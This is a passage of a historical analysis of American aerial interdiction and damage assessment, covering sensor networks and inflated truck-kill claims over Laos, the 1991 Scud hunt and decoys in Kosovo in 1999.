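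### Dummy trucks and staged fires

The evidence is better for decoys aimed at pilots and cameras. Nalty describes entire dummy truck parks with vehicles made of wood or canvas. The builders left them visible from the air but not obvious enough to arouse immediate suspicion. A dummy park could attract bombs, but it would not have set off the ground sensors, since nothing in it moved or made a noise. Comparing a photograph with readings from nearby sensors could therefore have helped to expose it, although a real park with its engines off would have been just as quiet.

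Dummy antiaircraft positions could do more than waste bombs. They served as bait to bring fighter-bombers within range of real guns hidden nearby.

The North Vietnamese sometimes put cans of fuel in wrecked trucks. When gunfire from an aircraft ignited the fuel, the flames blinded the infrared sensor and looked like a burning truck, so the crew could report a kill when it had hit only a wreck. Nalty doesn't say how many wrecks held fuel cans, so his account can't be used to estimate how much the trick added to the inflated kill claims.

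### Predictable attacks

Predictable American bombing made the defenders' work easier. Colonel William Skliar, who ran the Seventh Air Force's control center for air strikes during the 1970–71 dry season, complained that aircraft bombed essentially the same choke points every year at about the same time. He wrote that each choke point "looked like a small section of the surface of the moon". The North Vietnamese knew where they would need repair crews and antiaircraft guns, and trucks kept moving.

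Heavy bombing made some repairs easier. B-52s spread their bombs evenly over a large box, so relatively few hit the narrow road, and the rest broke up the soil around it. Eduard Mark, an Air Force historian quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, explains that repair crews could build a bypass through the loosened ground and fill a crater in the road with earth from the next crater.

Aircraft also scattered mines around the cuts in the roads to slow repairs. Major General Alton Slay, the Seventh Air Force's operations chief, strongly approved of one type with long triggers that spread out like a spider's legs. But Thieu said soldiers could clear these mines with hand grenades or thrown rocks, or by using ropes to drag tree branches across the triggers.

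Air patrols also left a daily gap around dusk. Fighters on day patrol usually returned to base late in the afternoon, at about the time their ground crews changed shifts, and the night patrols arrived later. AC-130 gunships, transport planes fitted with heavy guns, were the most effective truck hunters, but they could not safely fill the gap. Their black paint stood out against the evening sky, and even twilight blinded their infrared sensors. Convoys used these few hours with little interference, particularly in the 1971–72 dry season. Ground sensors could still detect them, but few aircraft were available to attack.

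Antiaircraft fire made all the other measures more effective. After President Johnson stopped the bombing of North Vietnam on November 1, 1968, the North Vietnamese moved guns into Laos. American estimates of the number of guns there rose from 166 at the end of November to 621 at the end of April 1969. Over four dry seasons, the gunners shot down more than 150 aircraft. They also forced crews to search from higher altitudes, where airborne sensors worked less well, and made it harder to plant ground sensors accurately.

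Deception probably contributed much less than these measures. Nalty attributes the campaign's failure to jungle cover, North Vietnamese resilience and control over the pace of the war, the limits of the technology, and poor American knowledge of the trail. His explanation does not include false signals.

The network still found targets despite the countermeasures. In one recording from a truck park, a single engine is running, then a voice shouts, horns sound and other trucks start up just before a jet attacks. In early 1971, infrared film showed a concentration of engine heat near Tchepone, a transport hub in Laos. Ground sensors confirmed that vehicles were there, and aircraft made an apparently successful attack. Such cases were not typical, since infrared film also missed truck parks that the Americans later found by other means.

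### The tanks of 1972

In March 1972 North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks and heavy artillery. Some forces crossed the border between the two Vietnams, and others came from bases along the trail. General Lucius Clay, who commanded the Pacific Air Forces, asked how the Americans had missed so many tanks, trucks and guns. One of his analysts, C. V. Sturdevant, replied on May 20 that the Americans had wrongly assumed the sensors covered enough of the road network, though the sensors themselves had not failed.

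Sturdevant suggested that much of the equipment had traveled at least part of the way on roads the Americans did not know about. This was a reasonable inference, because intelligence specialists had discovered several previously unknown roads during that same dry season and had almost certainly missed others.

The sensors may have detected some of the tanks without anyone recognizing them as tanks. Task Force Alpha had reported in June 1971 that it could not distinguish tanks and other diesel-powered tracked vehicles from vehicles with gasoline engines. A tank that crossed a sensor string could therefore have been recorded as a truck.

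Colonel Sheridan Moran, an Air Force intelligence officer, told Congress that the sensors had reported unusual traffic in southern Laos and just north of the border. "We knew all the time what was coming down," he said. He conceded that this traffic had not shown that North Vietnam planned a full-scale invasion instead of its usual infiltration. Moran had a reason to defend the sensors, since he was answering a congressman who objected to spending more on them. The House Appropriations Committee remained unimpressed. But American commanders had expected some kind of offensive. In January 1972 General Creighton Abrams, who commanded American forces in Vietnam, had asked permission to plant sensors farther north to watch for it.

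The North Vietnamese would not have had to send any false signals for their roads to stay unknown or their tanks to be mistaken for trucks. Sturdevant believed that sensors could detect a similar buildup if aircraft and ground patrols first found most of the roads and the Air Force then planted many more sensors. He concluded that in southern Laos the casualties and expense would have been prohibitive.

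## The dispute over how many trucks were destroyed

Sensors could detect trucks on the road but not strike damage, so the Air Force relied on reports from its aircrews, who hunted trucks mostly at night. Based on those reports, Seventh Air Force in Saigon claimed about 6,000 trucks destroyed or damaged in the dry season of 1968–69, 10,000 in 1969–70 and 20,000 in 1970–71. The last figure was higher than the American estimate of North Vietnam's entire truck fleet.

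### How a truck became a statistic

AC-130 gunships had the best view of their targets. They carried an infrared sensor, a low-light television camera and a detector that could pick up a truck's engine from 10 miles away. The crew watched for a hit and for any fire or secondary explosion, which might mean that the truck's fuel or cargo had ignited. Forward air controllers used night-vision scopes to judge the results of other pilots' bombing.

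Fighter crews who bombed on sensor data saw the least of their results. In 1970–71, the F-4s in the Commando Bolt program usually released their cluster bombs from 15,000 feet above the ground. When their wing asked to go up to 17,000 feet, Task Force Alpha objected that 15,000 feet already made the bombing less accurate and the results harder to see. Between July 1970 and March 1971, weather completely hid the results of nearly 40% of the Commando Bolt strikes on trucks. These details come from a once-secret study by CHECO (2020), the Air Force program that produced the wartime histories of Igloo White.

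Crews submitted their results in standard reports, and analysts at Seventh Air Force headquarters totaled them for each seasonal Commando Hunt campaign. The headquarters published the totals, and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) supported its methods.

| Dry season | Destroyed | Damaged | Total claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–69 | 4,356 | 1,653 | 6,009 |
| 1969–70 | 6,428 | 3,604 | 10,032 |
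| 1970–71 | 16,226 | 4,700 | 20,926 |
| 1971–72 | | | 10,689 |

Few people in this chain had a reason to lower the numbers. The commander of one special operations unit suspected that forward air controllers were "telling commanders what they want to hear". Washington also wanted good news, because President Nixon had begun withdrawing troops from South Vietnam in 1969 and counted on the bombing in Laos to prevent a major attack while they left. When Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, asked whether the bombing worked, the military commands gave encouraging answers, but the CIA, the State Department and the Defense Secretary's office were pessimistic. Kissinger sided with the commanders, whose view suited the withdrawal plan.

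### The gunship rules

Much of the increase in 1970–71 came from the AC-130s. Their crews claimed 12,741 trucks, or 61% of the total, and their average rose from 4.8 trucks per attack flight to 9.7. The Air Force had more AC-130s that season and had armed them better. All of them carried 40-mm cannon, which only one had carried the year before, with new shells lined with a metal that ignites on impact.

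The crews had also begun to count a truck as destroyed if a 40-mm shell hit it directly, even if nothing burned or exploded, and as damaged if a shell landed just short. No higher headquarters had ordered this change, and CHECO could not explain how it started. The crews relied on an estimate that one direct hit would destroy a truck and on reports that fragments did considerable damage from 10 to 30 feet away.

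Near the end of the season, the Air Force checked the rule at Bien Hoa, a base in South Vietnam, by having gunships fire at ordinary American trucks. The near misses did little significant damage beyond flat tires. Direct hits that caused no fire or explosion did not destroy the trucks, and in some cases a mechanic could easily have repaired the damage. Seventh Air Force then told the crews to report a truck as destroyed only if it exploded or burned after the hit. It left the season's reported totals alone but estimated what they would have been under the stricter rule:

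| 1970–71 | As reported | Under the stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed by AC-130s | 10,112 | 4,595 |
| Damaged by AC-130s | 2,629 | 6,137 |
| Destroyed by all aircraft | 16,226 | about 11,000 |
| Damaged by all aircraft | 4,700 | about 8,000 |

Nalty writes that the new criteria cut the season's total by 1,500 trucks, leaving more than 19,000. The estimates in CHECO imply a cut of about 2,000. Both figures make the correction look small because they combine destroyed and damaged trucks, and most of the doubtful kills were only reclassified from destroyed to damaged. The number destroyed fell by a third, and the AC-130s' share of it fell by more than half.

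Even under the stricter rule, a truck counted as destroyed was not necessarily a permanent loss to North Vietnam. At Bien Hoa, even a truck that burned for some time was not always a total loss. A fire could ruin the cargo but leave parts that mechanics could use to repair other trucks. CHECO therefore distinguishes a truck that met the criteria for "destroyed" from one that had left the enemy's inventory. The total could be inflated even when crews reported accurately under the rules.

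### Looking for the wrecks

The Air Force tried to confirm the claims with photographs. From December 1969 to June 1970, gunship and fighter units sent the coordinates of trucks they claimed to have destroyed directly to the 460th Tactical Reconnaissance Wing, which photographed the sites each day. The wing received requests covering 4,747 claimed kills and obtained good photographs for most of them. It confirmed 171 of the 4,747 claims, or 3.6%.

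The other 96% were not necessarily false. The wing's commander acknowledged that some coordinates were wrong, that the North Vietnamese moved damaged trucks under the trees, and that some trucks had probably been under foliage when they were destroyed. Even so, he thought the wing should have confirmed many more, and he warned against relying only on aircrews' reports. Later efforts to verify the claims in 1970–71 were no more successful.

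AC-130 crews also tried to videotape the output of their television cameras and infrared sensors. The tapes were a more direct check than photographs taken the next day because they showed the attack before anyone could remove a wreck. But fires and exploding shells tended to blind the cameras and sensors. Photo interpreters could verify no more than half of the reported hits, and a verified hit did not necessarily mean the truck was destroyed. In 1971–72 the recorders often broke down, so the Air Force kept a reconnaissance jet nearby to photograph the results.

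Many crew members remained confident that they were destroying trucks. Lieutenant Colonel Negus, an AC-130 pilot, said that his crews had fires going all the time and that rocks and logs do not make such big bonfires. He admitted that the next day's reconnaissance flight usually found nothing there, which he attributed to the North Vietnamese repairing the trucks or clearing them away. This is plausible, but anyone who accepted it could not treat an empty road as evidence against a claim that a truck had been destroyed.

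The fires that crews reported are a better clue. In 1969–70, crews attacking trucks reported about 22,000 fires and secondary explosions, or 2.2 for each truck claimed. The next year they claimed twice as many trucks but reported only about 16,300 of them, or 0.8 per truck. CHECO calls the decline curious, but it is what one would expect if crews had started to count trucks that did not burn.

### Six times the fleet

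At the end of the 1970–71 campaign, Task Force Alpha estimated that about 3,375 trucks were operating in southern Laos at any time. The campaign had lasted 203 days, from October 10 to April 30:

claims per day = 20,926 / 203 = 103

claims relative to the fleet = 20,926 / 3,375 = 6.2

At this rate, American aircraft would have hit as many trucks as the entire fleet contained every 33 days. The nightly figures looked less strange because Task Force Alpha believed that 50–60% of the trucks were on the road each night, so 103 claims amounted to only 5 or 6% of the night's traffic.

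The number of trucks destroyed could exceed the size of the fleet if North Vietnam kept replacing its losses. Task Force Alpha's sensor data allowed a rough check. It counted the trucks entering Laos from North Vietnam and subtracted those going back, which left about 4,500 for 1970–71. CHECO adds 1,500 for trucks that entered undetected or came from the existing fleet in Laos. That makes about 6,000 replacements, compared with the 16,226 trucks that American aircrews reported destroyed.

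Repairs could explain part of the gap. Suppose one crew hits a truck in November, mechanics repair it, a second crew damages it in January and a third burns it in March. The Air Force would have made three claims in good faith, but North Vietnam would have lost one truck. If North Vietnam permanently lost 6,000 trucks, there were an average of 3.5 claims for each one. Repairs would have to be very quick and successful to produce that average alone, but double reports and attacks on old wrecks probably added to the total. Wrecks cannot explain most of the claims, though, because most of the attacks in 1970–71 were on moving trucks.

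Two Air Force headquarters had already argued about whether enough trucks had entered Laos to replace those reported destroyed. In May 1970, Pacific Air Forces in Hawaii pointed out to Seventh Air Force that at most 2,100 trucks had entered Laos and stayed there during the season, although crews had reported 6,294 destroyed and 3,688 damaged. Seventh Air Force answered that the sensors missed much of the traffic because the North Vietnamese kept building roads and using routes with few sensors.

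This was true, but Seventh Air Force used the same sensors to estimate how many supplies entered and left Laos. If thousands of trucks could enter undetected, so could their cargo, and the headquarters could not be sure that little was getting through. To replace all the trucks reported destroyed in 1970–71, about 11,700 would have had to enter undetected or come from the fleet in Laos, which is more than two and a half times the number the sensors had found.

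### Doubters and defenders

In April 1971, the staff of a Senate foreign relations subcommittee wrote that most American officials, including Air Force officers, discounted the claims by about 30%. The staff noted that the total claimed for the past year greatly exceeded the embassy's estimate of the number of trucks in all of North Vietnam. The CIA and the DIA used a formula that cut the claims by 75%, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

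Discounting the 1970–71 count by 30% would leave about 14,600 trucks, and discounting it by 75% would leave about 5,200. The second figure is close to CHECO's estimate of 6,000 replacements and to the 5,000 to 6,000 trucks North Vietnam requested from its allies for the following fiscal year, some of them for use elsewhere. This agreement gives the lower figure some support, but the 75% discount was arbitrary and did not come from a sample of inspected wrecks.

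Some of the doubters had held senior posts in the air war. General William Momyer, who commanded Seventh Air Force from 1966 to 1968, later said that the number of trucks claimed destroyed had at times been twice the enemy's total inventory. Lieutenant Colonel Vaughn Gallacher, who worked in an Air Force control center for the region, called the figures for early 1971 "impossible to prove". General Slay, the operations chief at Seventh Air Force, doubted anyone could prove that Commando Bolt had destroyed a single truck.

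Colonel William Fairbrother, who commanded a special operations wing, said his crews had really destroyed the trucks they claimed, because a truck that didn't explode or burn "wasn't a kill". If his crews followed this rule, their claims are more trustworthy than most. But the AC-130s, which reported most of the kills, did not follow it until after the Bien Hoa test.

The evidence was also better for some aircraft than for others. The B-57G, a jet bomber modified for night attacks, averaged about 0.7 trucks destroyed or damaged per flight during a 90-day evaluation and 2.0 in the next two months. Its crews also reported many more fires and secondary explosions in those two months, so the improvement was probably not just a change in counting. Slay still considered the aircraft a disaster because it had poor sensors and used too much fuel.

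Air Force historian Eduard Mark defended the claims. He found that the number of trucks the Air Force claimed to have destroyed in Laos roughly matched the number North Vietnam imported. He did not regard the match as proof, but he saw no discrepancy large enough to discredit the claims from the start.

North Vietnam acquired fewer than 6,000 trucks a year from 1968 to 1970. American crews claimed to have destroyed 4,356 in the first dry season and 6,428 in the second, which is reasonably close to the number acquired. But the claim of 16,226 for 1970–71 is almost three times the upper limit for annual imports in 1968–1970, and even the revised figure of 11,000 is nearly double that limit.

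Nalty also objects that North Vietnam, which sharply increased its truck orders in 1971, may have been preparing for its 1972 offensive rather than replacing losses. About 80% of the Soviet trucks arrived at least six weeks before the attack. North Vietnam's imports of all kinds also nearly tripled in 1971, far more than it needed to replace what the bombing had destroyed on the trail. So although import figures can show that a claim of trucks destroyed is too high, they cannot confirm that a claim is correct.

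### Kill credits for the sensor program

Air Force generals also disputed the value of the sensors. Brigadier General Chester Butcher, who commanded Task Force Alpha in 1969–70, believed that forward air controllers already found more targets than the available aircraft could attack, and that the sensors only confirmed what the Air Force knew. General John Ryan, the Air Force chief of staff, valued them for intelligence but thought it debatable whether they had been worth the money.

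During that season, few sensor reports led to an attack. Task Force Alpha passed only about 4% of the truck movements it detected to the airborne command post, which passed about one in eight of those to a forward air controller or a strike aircraft. That was about one in 200 of the movements detected. The resulting attacks accounted for less than 1% of the trucks claimed in southern Laos.

In October 1970, Task Force Alpha began radioing its reports directly to gunships, fighters and forward air controllers. At first crews were skeptical and often didn't record whether a report had helped them. By March 1971 the staff was keeping better records. In March and April, Task Force Alpha passed on about 30% of the movements, and crews who received the reports claimed 1,885 trucks destroyed and 398 damaged, or a fifth of all claims for those months.

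This improved how information reached pilots and gave the sensor program a number that headquarters could compare with the gunships' results. But CHECO warns that the reports don't deserve full credit for these kills, since the crews might have found as many trucks by searching on their own. To measure the benefit, the Air Force would have needed to compare these crews with similar crews who received no reports.

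Commando Bolt had produced such numbers since 1969. Between October 1970 and April 1971, crews reported 338 trucks destroyed in 2,586 strikes on moving targets, along with 1,460 fires and secondary explosions. If no trucks appeared while an aircraft was waiting, it bombed one of several fixed targets chosen that day. Crews reported another 740 fires and explosions from these 1,150 strikes. Air Force analysts thought the counts were conservative because weather had hidden many results. Colonel Thomas Mathews, a later commander of Task Force Alpha, regarded Commando Bolt as an experiment and thought the bombs had very little chance of landing close enough to a truck to destroy it.

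The sensor program moved further toward directing attacks over the next two years. For the 1971–72 season, Task Force Alpha set up 33 areas for its new strikes based on sound alone. In March 1972 it began a project called KISS, for "kill in selective strings". F-4s waited within five minutes' flight of busy sensor strings and bombed a string directly when trucks set it off. The bombs might destroy the sensors, but the season was nearly over and the staff thought a chance of hitting trucks was worth losing them. Task Force Alpha reported success "on several occasions".

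Each of these programs had a sensible military purpose, and the records contain no evidence that officers adopted them to raise the totals. Their effect was still what Goodhart's law would predict. Strikes produced kills to count in the seasonal report, which watching traffic did not, however useful the information was. With KISS, the Air Force was prepared to destroy some of its means of measuring traffic to hit trucks.

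### From trucks to tons

The campaign was meant to keep supplies from reaching South Vietnam. General David Jones, who had been second in command at Seventh Air Force, said the campaign could have been completely successful without killing any trucks. General George Brown, who commanded Seventh Air Force until 1970, also warned that kills were not the only measure. His analysts nevertheless used the kill reports to calculate how many tons of supplies the bombing had destroyed.

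In 1968–69, analysts counted each destroyed truck as 2.09 tons of lost cargo and each damaged truck as 0.52 tons. The next season they counted one ton for a truck heading south and nothing for a truck heading north, which they assumed was empty. They also counted each fire or secondary explosion in a storage area as 750 pounds of destroyed supplies until March 24, 1970. They then raised that figure by a third, to 1,000 pounds, because intelligence suggested that the dumps held more than they had thought.

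For a time, the analysts estimated deaths in a similar way. They assumed that air strikes had killed 5% of the 85,900 soldiers thought to have entered Laos in 1968–69, then added the number they calculated had died in attacks on trucks, guns and depots, for a total of 20,723. Seventh Air Force later dropped this method but kept the calculation of tons.

Seventh Air Force reported that 66,196 tons of supplies started down the trail in the 1969–70 season. Of these, it said, air attacks destroyed 31,954 tons, the North Vietnamese used 15,266 on the way, and 18,976 reached the South. The last three figures add up exactly to the first, so at least one was probably calculated by subtraction rather than measured separately. Officials from the Defense Department, the CIA and the State Department objected that both the counting and the conversion to tons could contain large errors. They noted that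 Seventh Air Force had found its own first estimate of the supplies entering Laos to be 38% too low. It deserves credit for correcting the error itself, but the size of the correction also showed how uncertain the method was.

In 1970–71, Seventh Air Force estimated that 60,518 tons had entered Laos by the end of April and that 7,070 tons, or 11.7%, had gone on to South Vietnam and Cambodia. To calculate the second figure, the analysts relied almost entirely on sensors near the exits from Laos:

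supplies getting through = cargo of trucks detected near the exits − cargo of trucks reported destroyed beyond those sensors + a small allowance for boats

When crews wrongly claimed to have destroyed a truck between the sensors and the border, they lowered the estimated flow of supplies. The low estimate could not independently confirm that the air strikes had worked, because it partly depended on those claims.

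CHECO gives several other reasons to think the estimate was too low. By February 1971, sensors on Route 110A, the main road they monitored into Cambodia, had detected only 11 vehicles heading there. The American command in Vietnam suspected that the supplies were traveling down a nearby river and then crossing the border on oxcarts and bicycles. But boats made up less than 1% of the estimate. When South Vietnamese troops entered Laos that month to raid the trail, they found many more roads than the Americans had expected, including some invisible from the air.

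Supplies were also piling up near the border. In late December and early January, bombing at Ban Bac, far down the trail, set off more than 10,000 reported fires and secondary explosions. Pacific Air Forces calculated that about 5,000 more tons had arrived around Chavane, farther south, than had left. North Vietnam may have used some of these supplies and lost some to bombing. If all of them were in storage and later went south, the share getting through would rise from 11.7% to about 20%.

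Another error came from counting the same truck more than once. Captain Eugene Taylor examined the computer data for four nights in March 1971 and concluded that no more than 59.5% of each night's truck detections were of vehicles not already counted. A truck that stopped for repairs or fuel could drop out of the record and be counted as new when it set off again. Repeated counts would make the share of trucks getting through look too small if they occurred near the entrances, and too large if they occurred near the exits.

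The available estimates differ enormously. Thomas Thayer, who ran an office that analyzed the war for the secretary of defense, gave the highest.

| Estimate | Share getting through | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Seventh Air Force | 11.7% | October 1970 to April 1971 |
| Seventh Air Force, later count | about 14% | Same season, extended to June 1971 |
| Joint Chiefs of Staff | about a quarter | Year to October 1971, including stocks in southern Laos meant for the South |
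| General Momyer | about a quarter | 1970–71 dry season |
| Thayer | more than two-thirds | Not tied to one season |

Some of the difference comes from definitions, since the Joint Chiefs included supplies waiting in southern Laos and Seventh Air Force had not. But adjusting for such differences would not bring 11.7% close to two-thirds.

Even the lowest estimate did not mean that North Vietnam's army was running out of supplies. That estimate, 7,070 tons over seven months, comes to 33 tons a day. In early 1969, Seventh Air Force had estimated that the enemy needed 43 tons a day for normal military activity in South Vietnam, while the CIA and other pessimists thought 10 to 15 truckloads would be enough. The army could choose when to fight, so it could save supplies during quiet periods. The Air Force could therefore have destroyed most of the cargo on the trail without preventing an offensive.

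### The argument over results

The CIA dismissed tonnage calculations as a "numbers game". It preferred to judge the campaign by what North Vietnamese forces did in the South, and saw that they could still attack when they chose. In *Logistics Impact of Interdiction Operations in South Laos* (1970), a memorandum on that year's rainy season, the agency judged that the bombing and ground raids had destroyed few supplies, as it had expected.

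A study for the Defense Secretary's office after the 1969–70 season reached a similar conclusion about the whole campaign. It found that enough supplies had reached South Vietnam to support more fighting than the enemy had started, that the supply system still had spare capacity, and that North Vietnam's allies paid for most of the replacements. Before the Cambodian route closed in 1970, bombing in Laos had not affected the sources of 85% of the enemy's supplies.

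The Joint Chiefs replied that if North Vietnam had more capacity than it needed, it would not have kept expanding the trail, and its soldiers would not have been short of food, medicine and equipment. They believed that the bombing, together with other operations, had limited what the enemy could do. They also argued that North Vietnam could have used the trucks, machinery and trained workers at home if the trail had not needed them. These were fair objections, but an army may build spare capacity for a later offensive or hold back supplies while it waits for its opponent to leave.

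After the 1970–71 season, the Joint Chiefs concluded that North Vietnam could continue a long war almost indefinitely. They thought it had a marginal ability to mount limited offensives but could not sustain large ones in Cambodia and northern South Vietnam at the same time. Momyer took the absence of a major attack in the spring of 1971 as proof that the bombing had succeeded. A Defense Department review left open whether shortages had prevented an attack or North Vietnam had postponed one until more Americans had gone home.

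In the five months before the invasion of March 1972, Task Force Alpha estimated that on average 16% of the supplies entering Laos were getting through. Slay admitted that the enemy had gathered huge stocks despite the bombing, but argued that the offensive would have been much stronger without it.

Some evidence supports his view. When American aircraft left the trail to fight the invasion, the estimated share of supplies getting through rose to 50% in April. This suggests that the bombing had held back some supplies. But the data for April were incomplete, and North Vietnam had an urgent reason to move stocks forward. The analysts also had fewer reported kills to subtract because few aircraft were attacking the trail.

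Colonel Herman Gilster, an operations analyst who had worked for Seventh Air Force, offered a more favorable reading in 1977. He argued that the flow of supplies had peaked in 1969–70 and dropped sharply in the next two dry seasons, so North Vietnam might have invaded because its stocks in the South were shrinking and would soon be too low for further operations. He also thought that bombing might have damaged the distribution system so badly that not enough supplies reached the decisive battles. But he acknowledged that North Vietnam had controlled the pace of the fighting, and that small deliveries could do much to sustain its army when American and South Vietnamese troops were not pressing it on the ground.

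Gilster's explanation holds only if supplies really fell, and the estimates for those years came from a network that missed an unknown number of roads. Major General George Keegan, who ran intelligence at Seventh Air Force in 1968–69, later said that air power could impede perhaps 10 to 15% of the enemy's logistics. That is hard to reconcile with what his headquarters reported at the time, that only 18% of the cargo entering Laos had reached the South. Thayer thought the bombing probably did limit how much North Vietnam's forces could fight, but that the limit was high because they needed so few supplies.

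## Decoys and damage claims in Iraq in 1991 and Kosovo in 1999

Aircrews over Laos often could not see what they had hit. Twenty years later, American crews could put a laser-guided bomb on a single tank at night and bring back video of the impact. These advances made it far easier to destroy fixed targets at known locations, but they helped much less against small vehicles that moved and hid, and the video was easy to misread.

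### The hunt for Scud launchers

On January 18, 1991, a day after the American-led coalition began bombing Iraq, Iraqi crews started firing Scuds at Israel. Iraq had modified these Soviet ballistic missiles to fly farther, and they were too inaccurate to be of much military use. But coalition leaders feared that Israel would retaliate and Arab states would then leave the coalition, according to Rosenau's RAND study *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets* (2001).

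Planners had hoped to prevent the attacks by bombing the fixed launch sites in western Iraq during the first hours of the war. The U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), a study by civilian and military analysts, concluded that Iraq instead fired only from mobile launchers, most of which had probably left their bases by the end of August 1990. The fixed sites were real, but they worked as decoys by drawing the opening attacks while the mobile launchers were elsewhere.

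A mobile launcher is a heavy truck that carries a missile and raises it to fire. Iraqi crews hid theirs in gullies and culverts and under highway bridges. Soviet crews could take 90 minutes to prepare a launch, but the Iraqis had cut this to less than half an hour. They also avoided radio and radar signals that might have given them away, and probably received their orders by cable or courier.

After a launch, the crew drove off. The Pentagon calculated that a launcher could be five miles away within ten minutes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*. Since it could have gone in any direction, the area to search was a circle:

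area = π × 5² = about 78 square miles

Iraq also placed decoys in the launch areas. Some were crude, but United Nations inspectors who later oversaw the destruction of the best ones couldn't tell them from real launchers at more than 25 yards.

Aircrews had trouble finding launchers even without decoys. In late 1990, the Air Force parked a real Scud launcher and sent strike aircraft to look for it at night. The crews had its exact coordinates, but it was still "virtually impossible to find", especially with the missile lowered. On an infrared or radar display, it looked much like any other large truck.

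The same thing happened in the war. Iraqi crews fired more than 80% of their missiles at night, and patrolling aircrews saw the flash of a launch 42 times. They could locate the target well enough to drop a bomb in only eight of those cases. The U.S. Air Force survey concluded that telling a crew which square mile a missile had come from was generally not enough.

British ground patrols began searching western Iraq on January 20, and American teams joined them on February 7. When a patrol found a target, its report had to go through the air headquarters in Riyadh and a radar plane before reaching a strike aircraft. Even after officers improved this procedure, Rosenau reports, bombs took 50 minutes or more to arrive.

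### About 90 claims and no confirmed kills

Coalition aircrews reported destroying around 80 mobile launchers, and special forces claimed another nine to eleven. Pilots of the A-10, a slow ground-attack jet, claimed 51 of them. Commanders were more cautious in public. Time reports that during the war they announced the destruction of 16 mobile launchers and 30 fixed ones.

The survey could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any mobile launchers, though it said they might have destroyed a handful. Most of the objects they hit were probably decoys, tanker trucks or other things that looked like launchers on the sensors. The survey doesn't estimate how many were decoys, so the false claims can't all be attributed to Iraqi deception. Crews who could not recognize a real launcher at known coordinates would have made mistakes without any deception.

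Launcher counts also show that the claims were far too high. American intelligence estimated that Iraq had 36 mobile launchers when the war began, and 19 are known to have survived it. That leaves at most 17 losses from all causes. Some of the 19 may have been only parts of launchers, and one source cited by Rosenau gives the number of survivors as ten, which would allow 26 losses. The prewar estimate may have been too low, but Iraq would have needed more than 100 launchers to lose 90 and still have 19 left.

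Video did not prevent these errors. On January 30, American commanders played reporters a tape from an F-15E and said it showed at least three mobile launchers, and possibly seven, being destroyed. The survey found it far more likely that the vehicles were commercial fuel trucks. The tape was good evidence that the bombs had hit something, but it came from the same type of sensor that had failed to distinguish launchers from trucks in the 1990 trial.

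The size of the effort is also easy to overstate. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two* gives a total of 2,493 flights against Scud targets. The survey counted about 1,460 strikes, because many patrols found no launcher and bombed something else. Nearly half of these strikes hit fixed sites or possible hiding places such as culverts, and about 30% hit factories and other support facilities. Crews aimed only about 215 at objects they took to be mobile launchers.

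### What the hunt achieved

Iraqi crews fired 33 missiles in the first seven days of the war and 55 in the remaining 36, so the average fell from 4.7 a day to 1.5. The U.S. Department of Defense (1996) describes a drop from five a day in the first ten days to one a day in the last 33, and attributes the drop to the intensity of the hunt.

The hunt probably did contribute to the drop in launches, because crews who expect aircraft overhead have to spend more time hiding and moving. The U.S. Air Force survey considered this explanation plausible. But averages over long periods hide a later increase. The launch rate was lowest in the third and fourth weeks, and Iraq then fired about as many missiles in the last eight days as in the second week. Iraq may also have been saving missiles, since United Nations inspectors found 62 complete ones after the war.

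Rosenau compares two launch areas to test the effect of the ground patrols. The patrols searched the west, from which Iraq fired at Israel, but large numbers of Iraqi troops kept them out of the southern area from which it fired at Saudi Arabia. After the first week, the launch rates from the two areas were about the same. This suggests that the patrols added little to the effect of the aircraft. The comparison can't show how much effect the aircraft had, because they patrolled both areas.

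The hunt had a better political result. Israel stayed out of the war, and Rosenau argues that committing elite troops and the best strike aircraft helped persuade its government that it did not need to attack Iraq itself. Patriot air-defense missiles, which people at the time believed were stopping many Scuds, also helped. The hunt could therefore serve its main purpose without destroying any launchers, so the number destroyed was a poor measure of its success.

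### Bombing tanks on video

On the night of February 5, F-111F crews began using 500-pound laser-guided bombs against individual Iraqi tanks, a practice they called "tank plinking". Most airmen had thought tanks were nearly immune to bombing. The crews watched each attack on an infrared display and concluded that most of the bombs had destroyed their targets.

Analysts later examined the positions of three divisions of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops. Of the laser-guided bomb craters they identified, they could match only 35–45% to a destroyed or immobilized armored vehicle. This range excludes the 15–20% of bombs that fell wide because of malfunctions or weather. Including them lowers the success rate to 28–38%. This was still impressive, since few people had expected the method to work at all.

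Crews misread the infrared display even without any Iraqi deception. The bomb's explosion flooded the image, so a near miss looked like a direct hit, and crews could not always tell a tank from a truck or a self-propelled gun.

Other errors made the damage look smaller than it was. A direct hit could blow a tank into pieces too small for a photo interpreter to notice. A bomb designed to penetrate concrete could leave a neat hole in the roof of an aircraft shelter and wreck everything inside. Conspicuous damage could also mislead, because a shelter that showed it might be intact inside. At Ali Al Salem, an air base in Kuwait, an American inspection team ate lunch in an apparently undamaged shelter, then walked around the back and found that two bombs had hit it.

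These uncertainties mattered because commanders planned to start the ground offensive after air attacks had destroyed at least half of Iraq's armor and artillery in the area. In February, the CIA used satellite and aerial photographs to check the losses and could confirm far fewer than military headquarters was reporting. The dispute affected when soldiers would attack and how much resistance they could expect.

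### Dummies and silent radars in Kosovo

From March 24 to June 10, 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia to make its army and police stop attacking Albanians in the province of Kosovo and withdraw from it. Yugoslav units split into small groups and hid among trees and houses. In the RAND summary *Meeting the Challenge of Elusive Ground Targets*, Vick, Moore and colleagues (2002) conclude that such tactics worked in both the Gulf and Kosovo, particularly for mobile missiles and small units.

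The Yugoslavs also built decoys. After the war, Newsweek described guns made of logs on old truck wheels, an antiaircraft missile launcher made from the lined paper used for milk cartons, and a dummy bridge of plastic sheeting that NATO bombed repeatedly. In June 1999, The Independent's *Liberation Of Kosovo* reported that fake guns and painted roads had fooled NATO. Other press accounts mention dummy tanks with stoves or small fires inside, which would have given an infrared camera something warm to detect. These accounts don't establish how many bombs the decoys attracted.

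NATO aircraft carried missiles that homed in on radar signals, so Yugoslav air-defense crews concealed their radars by keeping them off most of the time, turning them on briefly and then moving. But batteries that relied on radar couldn't guide their missiles while it was off, and Yugoslav fire brought down only two NATO aircraft. Still, the surviving missiles and guns helped keep most pilots at medium altitude, where they had more trouble identifying vehicles.

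Silent radars also made damage harder to assess. If a radar stopped transmitting after NATO fired at it, the missile might have destroyed it or the crew might have switched it off.

### Four counts of the same losses

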